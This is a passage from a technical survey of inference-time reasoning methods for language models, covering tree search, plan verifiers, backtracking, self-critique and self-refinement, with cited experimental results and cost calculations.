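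When the rater's simulated accuracy was 80% or less, tree search did consistently worse than both simpler methods. At 90% it improved sharply and overtook them. Even with a perfect rater, its gain over reranking was statistically significant only on Spider, one of two sets of database questions, where accuracy rose from 71.0% to 76.2%. The gains on Bird, the harder set (27.0% to 29.3%), and on the maths problems were not significant.

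A search needs a more accurate rater partly because it produces more candidates. If each wrong candidate has a 10% chance of looking right, the chance that none of them does is 66% with four wrong candidates but only 12% with 20. A tree search also uses ratings to choose which partial plans to extend. Chen and colleagues observed that once a wrong partial program had a high score, the search stayed with it and explored little else.

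The real raters of early 2024 mostly fell short. Given one correct and one wrong program, GPT-4-Turbo scored the correct one higher about 76% of the time on the database questions and 94% of the time on the maths problems. The researchers did not run full searches with GPT-4-Turbo because of the cost. Running each program and giving the rater the result raised GPT-3.5-Turbo's rating accuracy from 67% to 90% on Spider, though this brings in information from outside the model. With a smaller rater that had program results and extra training, reranking reached 70.3% accuracy and tree search 67.5%. On Bird, reranking with this smaller rater took about 16 seconds per question and tree search about 266.

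The 90% threshold comes from one fairly weak generator on two kinds of task, so it shouldn't be generalized. The direction of the result probably applies more widely. Wei and colleagues report that search helps most when a program can reliably check the final result, as in mathematics and coding, and that more search can lower accuracy when ratings correlate poorly with correctness.

### When a chain is enough

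Search also adds little when the next step is easy to find. Kang, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *On the Empirical Complexity of Reasoning and Planning in LLMs*, found that 49 of the 50 school maths problems they examined can be solved by repeatedly picking an equation with a single unknown and solving it, so no step requires guessing what will be useful later. On such problems, a tree search did about as well as a single chain, and majority voting over several chains did better than the tree with the same number of tokens.

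The Game of 24 has no comparable rule for choosing the next equation. Kang and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B on 1,200 solutions, and it failed every test puzzle, whether it answered directly or wrote out the steps. Solutions are short and easy to check, but finding one seems to require trying alternatives. Kang and colleagues conclude that a chain is enough when working out the next step takes little computation, and that a tree helps when it takes more.

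Results on Blocksworld support this only when the model's individual steps are reliable. On problems with four blocks, a plain tree search did worse than asking GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 for the plan directly, because the models proposed so many illegal moves. When the model had to explain why each move was legal before proposing it, for example that the hand was holding one block and the other block was clear, tree search beat every other method, including a majority vote over 100 chains.

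### Comparing methods at equal cost

Tree search should be compared with a simpler method given the same resources. In the experiment by Yao and colleagues, sampling 100 chains of thought used about 6,700 generated tokens per puzzle, somewhat more than tree search. At least one of the 100 chains was correct for 49% of puzzles, while tree search solved 74%. The reported costs don't seem to match the token counts. Tree search used fewer tokens but cost $0.74 per puzzle, compared with $0.47 for the chains. At the prices implied by the paper's other figures, tree search's tokens would have cost about $0.38. Even if tree search really used twice the reported tokens, doubling the number of chains would probably not have closed the 25-point gap.

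In Wang and colleagues' tests on database questions, a larger total token budget barely improved the single-step agent's accuracy. Beam search and shallow lookahead soon levelled off, while FLARE kept improving. FLARE saved tokens partly by reusing the scores of similar routes. Without this reuse, it needed about 34,000 tokens instead of 21,000 to reach nearly the same accuracy.

Counting only generated tokens can flatter a search, because the rater also has to read every partial plan. Wei and colleagues propose that researchers report an approximate total for each problem:

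cost ≈ 2 × P₁ × T₁ + 2 × P₂ × T₂ + V

where P₁ and P₂ are the numbers of parameters in the generating and rating models, T₁ and T₂ are the tokens that each processes, and V is the cost of any outside check. If a model with ten billion parameters writes 5,000 tokens and a rater of the same size processes 20,000, the rating costs four times as much as the writing. A comparison based on written tokens alone would miss 80% of the computation.

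### Ideas from classical search

Conventional planning programs have searched trees for decades. Sharon (2026), in *Tree of Thoughts as a Classical Heuristic Search Problem*, translates the newer methods into their terms. A conventional search often ranks a partial plan by

f = g + h

where g is the cost so far and h estimates the cost still to come. If h never overestimates, the standard algorithm A* is certain to find a cheapest plan. In the three-block problem, all three blocks have to move and each move takes two actions, so a simple estimate gives h = 6 at the start. That is exactly the length of the shortest plan.

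A language model's rating of "sure" or "maybe" is an estimate of the chance of success rather than the remaining distance, and it comes with no such guarantee. Sharon compared 12 set-ups from published work and found none that calculated the heuristic h from an explicit model of the task. In some of them, programs checked finished plans exactly, but language models estimated how promising unfinished plans were.

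Conventional search programs also detect when two routes lead to the same state. In the Game of 24 example, taking 13 − 9 and then 10 − 4 leaves 4 and 6, as does the reverse order. A tree of thoughts stores the text of each route, so it treats the two results as different states and may explore both. Sharon lists reliably detecting such duplicates as an open problem when states are free text.

Hamm and Ajanovic (2026), in *Novelty-based Tree-of-Thought Search for LLM Reasoning and Planning*, tried to cut this waste using novelty, an idea from classical planning. A state's novelty is the size of the smallest set of facts that are true together for the first time in the search. For example, a state with B on C has novelty 1 if B has never been on C before. A planner can drop every state whose novelty exceeds a small limit. On the Game of 24, a limit of at most 3 was always enough to reach a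 solution, and the search could drop 88% of states on average.

For states written in ordinary language, the model was asked whether a new state was novel compared with those already visited. With Qwen3-14B in thinking mode, this check cut the average token use of a depth-first Blocksworld search from 330,000 to 18,000, while the number of problems solved fell from 47 to 42 out of 50. In Logistics, which involves delivering packages by truck and plane, token use fell from 69,000 to 9,000 and the number solved rose from 47 to 48. The check did not reduce token use on difficult maths problems.

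The model recognised duplicates reliably, but it made the right decision in at most one of 50 cases where a state was new and the classical rule would still have dropped it, so it was not really measuring novelty. An ordinary program could find exact duplicates with very little computation if the states were in a standard format.

### What the model contributes to the search

In an air travel experiment by Kang and colleagues, the model's contribution is unusually easy to separate from the program's. The task was to find a route between two cities using direct flights. In the tree version, the model only named the direct flights from a given city, and a handwritten breadth-first search assembled the route. This worked better than asking GPT-3.5 for the whole route, especially between medium-sized cities. The model had to recall much less in the tree version. With 1,000 cities and ten flights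 from each, the search needs only a list of 10,000 flights, while a table of the best next stop for every pair of cities has about a million entries.

The program elicited facts about flights that the model had already learned, then built the plan itself. When GPT-3.5 wrote out the breadth-first search instead, it did about as well as the handwritten program, even with only a brief description of the algorithm and no worked example. GPT-4 was less reliable at this without examples.

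How people divide a task into steps for the model can matter as much as the search. Kang and colleagues significantly improved Tree of Thoughts on the Game of 24 by having the model choose two numbers first and the operation second, and by adding written steps for assembling the final equation. Hamm and Ajanovic found that their basic tree search solved no Blocksworld problems until they added a hint about the difference between picking up and unstacking a block. In both cases, the researchers knew where the model was going wrong and changed the prompt to address it.

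The Game of 24 is also small enough to solve without a language model. Its complete tree contains about 3,700 states on average by Hamm and Ajanovic's count, and a short conventional program can find every solution by checking them all. GPT-4's 74% therefore measures how well the model proposed and rated steps, and the search code would have done better with exact arithmetic in place of the model. The model could evidently do most of the calculations and often recognise a promising set of numbers, but it did not use these abilities before committing to a first equation. The search produced solutions by making the model apply them to many alternatives.

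For crosswords and open-ended writing, however, no short program can list and judge the options, so the search depends on what the model knows. Running the same search code with random ratings would measure how much the model's judgement adds. The closest test here is a crossword search that ignored the model's ratings when deciding which branches to drop. The share of correct words fell from 60% to 42%, still well above the 16% from a single chain of thought.

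External search can add less once a model can solve a problem in its own chain of thought. In Hamm and Ajanovic's Blocksworld tests, GPT-5 solved every problem when simply asked for a plan, while Qwen3-14B, asked the same way in thinking mode, solved 23 of 50. The results do not show whether GPT-5 searched through alternatives in its reasoning or had learned a method that made searching unnecessary.

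## Checking a plan and backtracking

Tree search guards against a bad step by keeping several partial plans and comparing them. A simpler wrapper program keeps only one plan. The model proposes a step, and a checker tests it. If the step is wrong, the program deletes it and asks the model for another. The checker only has to detect errors, while tree search has to estimate how promising each partial plan is.

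### The cost of checking every step

In the earlier example of a 200-step plan with a 1% error rate per step, the model needs about 202 step attempts if a perfect checker tests every step. If the checker can test only finished plans, the model writes about 7.5 plans on average, or 1,490 steps. For a 1,000-step plan, the model needs about 1,010 step attempts when every step is checked and about 23 million when only finished plans are.

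The checks themselves also cost something. Suppose the program checks after every m steps and returns to the last accepted point when a check fails. A block of m steps is correct with probability (1 − e)^m, where e is the error rate, so a plan of L steps takes on average

L / (1 − e)^m

step attempts. The table applies this to the 200-step plan, assuming that every check costs as much as writing ten steps, however many steps it covers.

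| Steps between checks | Steps written | Checks | Total cost, in steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 202 | 202 | 2,222 |
| 10 | 221 | 22 | 442 |
| 25 | 257 | 10 | 360 |
| 50 | 331 | 6.6 | 397 |
| 200 | 1,493 | 7.5 | 1,567 |

A short program that tests rules uses almost no compute, so it can run at every step. When the checker is a language model, checking less often can use less compute overall, even though more work has to be redone.

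The savings are larger when the model is less reliable. If only one of two options is right at each of 20 steps, and the model picks at random, it needs about a million complete attempts when only finished plans are checked, but about 40 step attempts when each step is checked. Rohatgi and colleagues prove a general version of this exponential gap. However, their step checker must give the probability that each partial plan will end in success. Computing that exactly requires looking ahead to how the plan could continue, which is usually intractable.

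### Errors that a retry cannot fix

The calculation assumes that an error can be detected as soon as the model makes it. Checking only whether each step is legal does not guarantee this, because in the path-star task, for example, every step along a wrong arm is legal.

Backtracking can make up for some delay in a checker's scores. Rohatgi and colleagues describe a checker whose scores lag one step behind, so every option for the next step gets the same score. A method that uses these scores only to choose the next step does no better than the model alone. But after the model writes another step, the score shows whether the previous step was bad, and a method that can backtrack can then undo it.

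The program must also be able to undo the step. It can easily delete text, but an agent that has sent an email can't unsend it by deleting the record. A wrapper for such an agent has to check each action before carrying it out.

Finally, retrying helps only if the next attempt has a real chance of turning out differently. A model that always fails at the same two steps out of 200 has an average error rate of 1%, but retrying will never get it past the first one. In Checkers Jumping, o4-mini similarly kept miscounting the same rows of pieces.

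### When the checker makes mistakes

VAL is the standard sound verifier for plans written in PDDL. If a plan for the three-block problem began by picking up A, VAL would reject it because C is on top of A. But VAL checks plans only against the PDDL files, so if the files for a delivery task leave out a truck's weight limit, VAL will accept plans that overload the truck.

A checker that sometimes rejects correct plans mostly costs extra attempts. Accepting wrong plans is worse, because the loop stops there. Suppose 20% of a model's plans are correct, and the checker accepts 90% of correct plans and 20% of wrong ones. Out of 100 plans, it accepts 18 correct ones and 16 wrong ones, so only 53% of the accepted plans are correct. In general, if a share p of plans is correct and the checker accepts a share a of the correct ones and b of the wrong ones,

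share of accepted plans that are correct = a × p / (a × p + b × (1 − p))

The number of retries does not appear in this formula, because retrying makes the checker more likely to accept some plan but doesn't change the chance that the accepted plan is correct. Cutting b from 20% to 1% would raise the share to 96%, while increasing a from 90% to 100% would raise it only to 56%. Requiring each plan to pass two checks would raise it to 84% if the checker's mistakes were independent, but would not raise it at all if the checker made the same mistake both times.

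Over a set of problems, more retries can lower the share of accepted plans that are correct. Suppose the model's plans are correct 80% of the time on half the problems and 2% of the time on the other half. After one attempt at each problem, 76% of the accepted plans are correct. With unlimited attempts, the checker eventually accepts a plan for every problem, but only 52% of these plans are correct, because most of the plans accepted late are wrong plans for hard problems. If a wrong plan does as much harm as a correct one does good, stopping after two attempts is best.

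In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) found this pattern in programming. They let models retry until a program passed the tests in HumanEval, a set of short coding tasks, then used the more thorough tests of HumanEval+ to find faulty programs that had passed. Weaker models produced more of these programs, and some of these models could not have matched a single attempt by GPT-4o even with unlimited retries. When the harm from a wrong program was set at four times the benefit of a correct one, the best number of attempts was five or fewer for all four models compared.

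*Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) reports a similar problem in mathematics, where automatic marking accepted some solutions that human markers rejected. These false positives were more common on harder benchmarks, and sampling more solutions did not close the gap between automatic and human marking.

### GPT-4 as the checker of its own plans

The best-known early tests of self-verification used GPT-4. In *Can Large Language Models Really Improve by Self-critiquing Their Own Plans?*, Valmeekam, Marquez and Kambhampati (2023) gave it 100 Blocksworld problems. They prompted GPT-4 to write a plan, then prompted it separately to judge whether the plan was valid and identify any errors. A program sent the criticism back for another attempt, repeating the cycle up to 15 times. GPT-4 solved 40 problems with a single plan, 55 when it checked its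 own plans and 88 when VAL, an external plan validator, checked them.

GPT-4 approved 92 of the 100 final plans, including 38 that were invalid. There were 45 invalid final plans in all, so Valmeekam and colleagues report a false positive rate of 84%. This rate overstates how often GPT-4 approved invalid plans, because the loop stopped at the first approval and the count leaves out the invalid plans GPT-4 had rejected earlier.

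The later study *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models* (Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati, 2024) gives a better estimate. GPT-4 approved 64 of 345 invalid Blocksworld plans (19%) and rejected 24 of 155 valid ones (15%). These rates are still uncertain, because they imply an overall accuracy of 82%, but the paper reports 72%.

Stechly and colleagues also compared several ways of using a checker, on 100 problems per task. In graph colouring, the model has to colour the points of a network so that no two linked points have the same colour. Mystery Blocksworld is Blocksworld with its vocabulary disguised. The table shows the percentage of problems solved. In every column except the first, the model could give up to 15 answers per problem.

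| Task | Single answer | GPT-4 checks | Sound verifier, "wrong" only | Sound verifier, first error named | Sound verifier, no feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game of 24 | 5 | 3 | 36 | 38 | 28 |
| Graph colouring | 16 | 2 | 38 | 37 | 40 |
| Blocksworld | 40 | 55 | 60 | 87 | 68 |
| Mystery Blocksworld | 4 | 0 | 10 | 8 | 9 |

GPT-4's own checks made the results worse on three of the four tasks. In graph colouring, GPT-4 rejected 113 of 118 correct colourings, so the program often ended with an incorrect one. In the Game of 24, it sometimes worked out that an expression equalled 24 and still marked it wrong.

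In the last column, the program sent the same prompt every time and kept any answer that the sound verifier accepted. On graph colouring and Mystery Blocksworld, this worked about as well as giving the model feedback. On the Game of 24, it did worse than feedback with 15 answers, but reached 42% with 25. Repeating the same prompt also uses far fewer tokens than including all the earlier attempts. Stechly and colleagues conclude that most of the improvement comes from generating enough guesses and checking them with a sound verifier.

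That conclusion fits Blocksworld less well. Success was 87% when the feedback named the first faulty action, compared with 60% when the feedback was only "wrong" and 72% for 25 fresh answers. With 100 problems, these gaps are too large to be chance. Valmeekam and colleagues had found a smaller difference in the same direction, 86% against 74%, on 50 problems.

If GPT-4 had had a 40% chance of solving each Blocksworld problem, 15 fresh answers would have solved nearly all of them. Even 25 answers left 28 problems unsolved, so on many of these GPT-4 must have rarely or never written a valid plan for VAL to select. When VAL named the first error, GPT-4 solved at least 15 of the 28, so for those problems the feedback did more than pick out a plan that GPT-4 was likely to write anyway.

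### Models propose, programs check

*LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks* (Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues, 2024) proposed a general design based on such findings. A language model generates a plan, outside critics test different aspects of it, and the program returns the problems they find to the model. If the critics are sound, any plan that passes every test is sound too, but the model must still generate a good enough plan to pass. The model can also translate plans into the critics' format and help experts write the descriptions that the critics use.

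Kambhampati and colleagues argue that language models can't plan on their own, partly because only about 12% of GPT-4's plans were executable and reached the goal. Gemini 3.1 Pro's results on PDDL tasks have since made that claim outdated. There is still a case for having outside critics check plans, since even a strong planner makes mistakes.

The harder problem is writing the critics. *Robust Planning with Compound LLM Architectures* (2024) applied the design to travel planning and other everyday planning tasks, in four domains where the problem statement contains everything needed for a workable plan. Real requests often leave out some requirements, so critics can't test for them.

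A sound verifier can also select plans for training. In *Governance Records as Supervision*, Salas (2026) tested the reasoning model Qwen3-14B on 32 Blocksworld problems in which the situation changed partway through a plan. The model had up to eight attempts at each problem and produced plans that VAL accepted for 24 of them. Salas then trained the same model on those 24 plans to answer without reasoning first. On 80 new problems, this raised the number of accepted plans from one to 57. The original model produced 30 with reasoning turned on. Unlike a wrapper, training changes the weights, but 24 of the model's own plans contain little new information, which suggests that it already had much of the ability.

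VAL's role in that improvement is less clear. In a first comparison, training on plans chosen by VAL led to 102 correct answers out of 160, compared with 69 when the model chose the plans itself. Eight further pairs of training runs showed no reliable difference.

### Is checking easier than planning?

People hope that language models can check their own plans partly because checking a plan is computationally easier than finding one. Checking a Blocksworld plan takes one pass through its actions, while finding a shortest plan is NP-hard. Kambhampati and colleagues argue that this difference doesn't matter if a language model retrieves rough matches from its training data instead of running an algorithm. They see no reason to expect good criticism from a model unless its training included corrections as well as correct answers.

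Training can, however, produce a model that checks answers well but cannot generate correct ones. A Hamiltonian cycle is a route that visits every point of a network once and returns to the start. Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, trained a small language model to score real cycles above false ones. On new networks, it ranked the real cycle higher 99.3% of the time but generated no correct cycles. The score measured how much training had raised an answer's probability, so a correct answer could score well and still be extremely unlikely. This model could not solve the problem by proposing and checking its own answers, because none of its proposals would be correct.

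Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, distinguish the gap between generating and checking answers in factual recall from the gaps in computation and matters of taste. They taught eight open models invented facts, such as the cure for a made-up disease. The models could confirm a fact before they could state it, and during training on unrelated facts they could still confirm it after they could no longer state it. When further training changed the answer, the models stated only the new one but confirmed both the old and the new. A model that confirms incompatible answers would be a poor verifier. The experiments also don't show that models check plans well, because checking a plan is a computational task and the experiments did not cover those.

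*Enhancing LLM Planning Capabilities through Intrinsic Self-Critique* (Bohnet, Kamienny and colleagues, 2025) gives the best evidence that a model can check its own plans. Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote a plan, checked it and tried again up to ten times, with its earlier plans and criticisms in the prompt. The paper compared different instructions for the check on 1,000 Blocksworld problems with three to seven blocks. The first plan was correct about 56% of the time.

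| Instructions for the check | Final plans correct (%) |
|---|---|
| Reason step by step about whether the plan is correct | 57.5 |
| Verify each action | 64.0 |
| For each action, test its preconditions and write the new state | 74.4 |
| The same, with the definitions of the actions | 79.5 |
| The same, with eight example checks and a vote over five checks | 84.6 |

With the vaguest instructions, the model approved most plans immediately. The better instructions made it simulate the plan one action at a time, so each test needed only the current state and that action's definition. On problems with three to five blocks, the full method raised accuracy from 49.8% to 89.3%, close to the 91.5% the same loop reached with VAL. GPT-4o improved from 42.8% to 64.2% with a simpler version, while the smaller Gemma 2 27B did not improve on Blocksworld.

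This is good evidence of elicitation, since Gemini 1.5 Pro could apply the rules but often broke them when writing a plan. The eight example checks added a little outside information, because Bohnet and colleagues kept only those whose verdicts matched a PDDL validator's, but the method worked almost as well without them. A more important limitation is that the planner did not use a chain of thought, so the model had no chance to write out the states until the check. Writing them out while planning might have produced part of the same gain without a separate check.

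Mathematical proofs are harder to check than Blocksworld plans because no short list of preconditions settles whether a step is valid. In *Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025), experts spent over 500 hours marking 1,860 steps in proofs by GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4. The problems came from recent competitions such as the International Mathematical Olympiad. *Hard2Verify* then tested whether 29 models could find the errors.

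GPT-5 was the best checker, with an average accuracy of 87% when right and wrong steps counted equally. Weaker models approved almost everything. Judging from its scores, Llama-3.3-70B accepted about 98% of correct steps and 90% of wrong ones. If it judged whole plans at those rates, and 20% of the plans were correct, only about 21% of the plans it accepted would be correct.

Pandit and colleagues found that the three models usually graded a larger share of their own steps correctly than they had written correctly, and took this to suggest that checking is easier than solving. But a checker that approved every step would score the same as the model's share of correct steps, so a higher score shows only that the model rejected more wrong steps than correct ones. Gemini 2.5 Pro was also worse at finding errors in its own proofs than in those of the other two models.

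As in Blocksworld, the checkers improved when they could work through the steps. More reasoning raised the score of OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120B from 61 to 75 out of 100. A majority vote over up to 16 quick checks made almost no difference for the smaller gpt-oss-20B.

### Models trained to backtrack

A model can also learn to search within its own chain of thought, by trying a step, recognising a dead end and going back. In *To Backtrack or Not to Backtrack*, Qin, Alvarez-Melis and colleagues (2025) tested whether this is worth the extra text. They trained small models from scratch on Countdown with four numbers and on hard Sudoku puzzles. For each game, one model learned from complete records of a depth-first search, including the dead ends, and searched within a single long answer. The other learned only from correct solutions and gave many independent answers. With equal computation,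 the independent answers solved more Countdown puzzles, but backtracking solved more Sudoku puzzles.

Qin and colleagues attribute the difference largely to the depth of the search. A Countdown solution has only three steps, so starting again wastes little work. A hard Sudoku puzzle has about 60 empty cells, and starting again discards every cell the model has filled in correctly. When they chained two Countdown puzzles together, the advantage of independent answers shrank and sometimes reversed. Filling in ten more Sudoku cells at the start reduced the advantage of backtracking for the larger of two models, but the result was less clear for the smaller one.

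The backtracking model also had the same weaknesses as the search it learned from, which solved only 57% of the Countdown training puzzles. It tended to make many mistakes on the puzzles where that search did, and larger versions did no better. The model trained only on solutions usually needed fewer than ten attempts on the puzzles it solved.

Writing out every step also wasted computation, because the computation needed for attention grows with the square of the text's length. Qin and colleagues trained another backtracking model on records that skipped the last search step, so it had to work out that step internally. It solved 124 of 200 test puzzles, compared with 102 for the original model, and did about as well as independent answers.

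The independent answers had an important advantage because a puzzle counted as solved if any of them was correct, which is equivalent to having a sound verifier choose among them. When Qin and colleagues instead used a majority vote on Countdown, voting over many answers did about as well as taking a single answer. On tasks without a reliable checker, the comparison might therefore favour backtracking even when the search is shallow.

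Reinforcement learning on the same Countdown puzzles affected the two models differently. The direct-solution model rose to about 42% accuracy with a single answer, but before this training it could already solve all of those test puzzles within 64 attempts. Its answers also became less varied, so extra attempts helped less. The backtracking model reached nearly 70%, above the 57% of the search it had imitated, and its mistakes became less like that search's. It appears to have found better ways to search, although it may already have used some of them in rare samples before this training.

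## Self-feedback and revision

In self-feedback, the model criticizes its own answer and uses that criticism to revise it. The faulty answer stays in the prompt, unlike in backtracking. Revising an answer this way is harder than judging it right or wrong, because the model also has to find the error and know how to fix it.

### Self-Refine

The best-known version of this loop comes from Madaan, Tandon and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Refine*. It uses one model with three prompts:

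1. The model writes a draft.
2. The model reads the task and the draft, and writes feedback.
3. The model reads the task, all the earlier drafts and all the earlier feedback, and writes a new draft.

The program repeats steps 2 and 3 until the feedback indicates that the draft is good enough, up to a limit of four rounds. The feedback prompt includes examples of criticism that name a specific fault and propose a specific change. In one case, the model wrote a loop to add the numbers from 1 to N. The feedback was that the loop was slow and could be replaced with the formula N(N + 1)/2, which the next draft used.

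Across seven tasks, the gains were large where quality depended on style or on meeting a list of requirements, and close to zero on school maths. ChatGPT solved about 75% of the maths problems at the first attempt, but its feedback was "everything looks good" for 94%, so it must have approved at least three quarters of its wrong answers. When an outside source identified the wrong answers, accuracy rose by more than five percentage points.

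Madaan and colleagues also read 35 failed revisions of programs and maths solutions. The feedback put the error in the wrong place in 33% of them and suggested an unsuitable fix in 61%. The model failed to carry out good feedback in only 6%.

### Reflexion

*Reflexion* (Shinn, Berman and colleagues, 2023) applied written feedback to whole attempts at a task. An evaluator, such as a set of tests or a simulated environment, scores each attempt. If the attempt fails, the model reads a record of it and writes a short lesson. The next attempt starts from the beginning, with up to three recent lessons in the prompt.

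In one ALFWorld task, an agent had to examine a mug with a desk lamp. It picked up the mug, went to the wrong desk and tried to use a lamp that was not there. It concluded that it should have gone first to desk 1, where it had seen the lamp, and then looked for the mug. Its second attempt succeeded. The lesson changed the order of the plan, but it also included the lamp's location, which the agent had learned only by exploring.

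An agent based on GPT-3 eventually completed 130 of 134 ALFWorld tasks (97%) this way, about 22 percentage points more than an agent that retried without writing lessons. On the online shopping benchmark WebShop, writing lessons did not help. Shinn and colleagues think the agent needed to try more varied searches than its lessons suggested.

The table gives GPT-4's results with both methods. For dialogue, the figures are the shares of comparisons that the first and revised replies won.

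| Method and task | Outside information | First attempt | After revision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-Refine, dialogue replies | None | 25.4 | 74.6 |
| Self-Refine, text using 20 to 30 given words | None | 15.0 | 45.0 |
| Self-Refine, school maths | None | 92.9 | 93.1 |
| Reflexion, questions about supplied articles | Whether the answer was correct | 68 | 80 |
| Reflexion, HumanEval programs | Results of running the model's own tests | 80.1 | 91.0 |
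| Reflexion, MBPP programs | Results of running the model's own tests | 80.1 | 77.1 |

In the programming experiments, the feedback came only partly from the model. GPT-4 wrote the tests, but running them showed what its program actually did. On MBPP, another set of short programming tasks, 16% of the programs that passed these tests were wrong, compared with 1.4% on HumanEval. This difference explains why the method lowered accuracy on MBPP and raised it on HumanEval.

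On 50 hard Rust programming problems, GPT-4 solved 60% at the first attempt and 68% with both tests and written lessons. It solved 60% with tests alone and 52% with lessons alone. Each eight-point difference is only four problems, but the drop with lessons alone is plausible because, without tests, the model had no way to check whether a program was already correct before changing it.

### Repaired and spoiled answers

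Let a be the accuracy of the first answers, f the share of wrong answers that revision repairs, and b the share of right answers that it spoils. Accuracy after revision is

a(1 − b) + (1 − a)f

Suppose a = 0.8, f = 0.2 and b = 0.1. Out of 100 answers, revision spoils eight of the 80 right ones and repairs four of the 20 wrong ones. Accuracy falls to 0.76, even though the model repairs wrong answers at twice the rate at which it spoils right ones.

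To break even, the repairs have to equal the losses, so (1 − a)f = ab. Revision therefore raises accuracy only if

f / b > a / (1 − a)

If a model starts at 80% accuracy, revision raises its accuracy only when the repair rate (the share of wrong answers it corrects) is more than four times the spoil rate (the share of correct answers it makes wrong). At 95%, the repair rate has to be more than 19 times the spoil rate, because the model has few wrong answers to correct and many correct ones it could spoil.

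Solving the same condition for a gives a < f / (f + b), where the upper bound is two thirds in this example. Dziri and colleagues used a formula of the same form for recovery from errors in a long calculation. If the two rates stayed constant, repeated revision would move accuracy towards two thirds, whether it started above or below.

If an outside signal identifies the wrong answers, the program revises only those, so b is zero. Accuracy then can't fall, however poor the model's feedback is.

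### What the early gains depended on

Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, introduced the term intrinsic self-correction for revision without outside feedback. They ran up to two rounds of revision under two conditions. In one, the program stopped the revision as soon as the answer matched an answer key. In the other, the model decided whether to keep its answer.

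| Model and benchmark | First answer | With the answer key | Without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, school maths | 75.9 | 84.3 | 74.7 |
| GPT-3.5, common-sense questions | 75.8 | 89.7 | 41.8 |
| GPT-4, school maths | 95.5 | 97.5 | 89.0 |
| GPT-4, common-sense questions | 82.0 | 85.5 | 80.0 |

Every gain disappeared without the answer key. The largest gain, on common-sense questions, required hardly any ability to correct mistakes. Each question has five options, so a program that rejected wrong answers and had the model guess a new option up to twice would fix half of them. That would have raised GPT-3.5's accuracy to 87.9% and GPT-4's to 91%. GPT-3.5 did slightly better than this, and GPT-4 did worse.

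Huang and colleagues also objected that earlier comparisons did not account for the number of responses each method used. In a debate, several copies of a model criticise one another's answers and then answer again. On school maths, a debate that used nine responses scored 83.0%, while a majority vote over nine independent answers scored 88.2%.

Finally, Huang and colleagues objected that in the Self-Refine task with 20 to 30 given words, the first prompt did not clearly tell the model to use all of them, whereas the feedback prompt asked which were missing. ChatGPT's drafts covered 44% of the words, and its revisions covered 67%. When Huang and colleagues put the full instruction in the first prompt, ChatGPT covered 81.8% in a single attempt, and revision then lowered this to 75.1%. Much of the original gain therefore came from stating a requirement that the first prompt had not made clear.

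### Mixed results in 2026

Later models can sometimes improve their answers without help. Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, tested five models on several kinds of task. The largest gains came on SAT, a logic problem in which the model must set each variable to true or false so that every clause of a formula is true. All five models improved, and revision changed a right answer to a wrong one in at most 2.1% of problems. Results were mixed on BBEH, a set of difficult reasoning tasks, and HLE, a set of expert-level questions.

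*When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?* (Zhang, 2026) examined 29 open-weight models. Revision lowered accuracy in 20 of 28 cases on BoolQ (yes-or-no questions about a passage), 10 of 28 on school maths, and 9 of 26 on Corr2Cause, which tests inferences from correlation to causation. It also produced some very large gains. The table combines cases from both studies, with repair and spoil rates calculated from the studies' counts or percentages.

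| Model and task | First accuracy | Wrong answers repaired | Right answers spoiled | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5, SAT | 75.6% | 74% | 0% | 93.6% |
| Mistral Large, SAT | 34.6% | 50% | 6% | 65.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, BBEH multiple choice | 35.0% | 20% | 38% | 34.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, HLE multiple choice | 16.5% | 19% | 52% | 23.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, school maths | 17.4% | 35% | 19% | 43.0% |
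| Llama-3.1-70B, BoolQ | 89.3% | 35% | 5% | 88.2% |

The two Llama models corrected the same share of their wrong answers. The smaller model changed right answers to wrong ones far more often, but its accuracy still rose about 26 points because few of its initial answers were right. The larger model's accuracy fell by a point because it started at 89%, which left few wrong answers to correct.

Some of these gains are weak evidence of self-correction. On HLE, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite corrected 19% of its wrong answers, about what random guessing among five options would achieve, and changed over half of its right answers to wrong ones. Llama-3.1-8B's first score on school maths is very low for that model, which suggests that the first prompt left it little room to reason. The second attempt may have helped mainly by giving it more room.

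The SAT results are more convincing. Suppose the formula requires "x or y", "not x, or z", and "not y, or not z", and the model sets all three variables to true. The third clause fails, and changing y to false fixes it. To avoid the mistake, the model would have had to take z into account before writing a value for y. During revision, all the values are already in the prompt, so the model can check one clause at a time without looking ahead. Blocksworld plans can similarly be checked one action at a time, and Gemini 1.5 Pro corrected them well once its instructions required it to check every action.

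Huang and colleagues asked why a model that can correct an answer would not give the correct one in the first place. One possible answer is that, on tasks like SAT, errors are easier to find in a finished answer than to avoid while producing it. On a common-sense question, a second reading gives the model nothing new to check, and a request to look for problems may push it towards another plausible option. Across the BBEH tasks, Stav and colleagues found larger gains where answers were easier to verify (a rank correlation of 0.65), though the figure is only a rough guide because language models rated how verifiable each task was.

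The SAT experiment shows that the models could improve their answers unaided. It did not compare revision with other uses of the same computation, such as drawing several fresh answers, so it does not show that revision was the best way to improve them. Writing out a criticism before each revision may itself help. In *Refining Over Resampling* (2026), adding this step raised Qwen2.5-1.5B's accuracy on MATH500 from 55.6% to 58.0%.

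### Deciding when to revise

Because revision helps some answers and harms others, Zhang compared always keeping the first answer, always replacing it, and using a small classifier to decide. The classifier uses features of the first answer, such as the model's confidence, to predict whether revising it would be worthwhile. For Qwen2.5-7B on BoolQ, keeping every first answer gave 80.8% accuracy, replacing every one gave 72.3%, and using the classifier gave 86.0%, so the first answers evidently contained information about which ones to revise.

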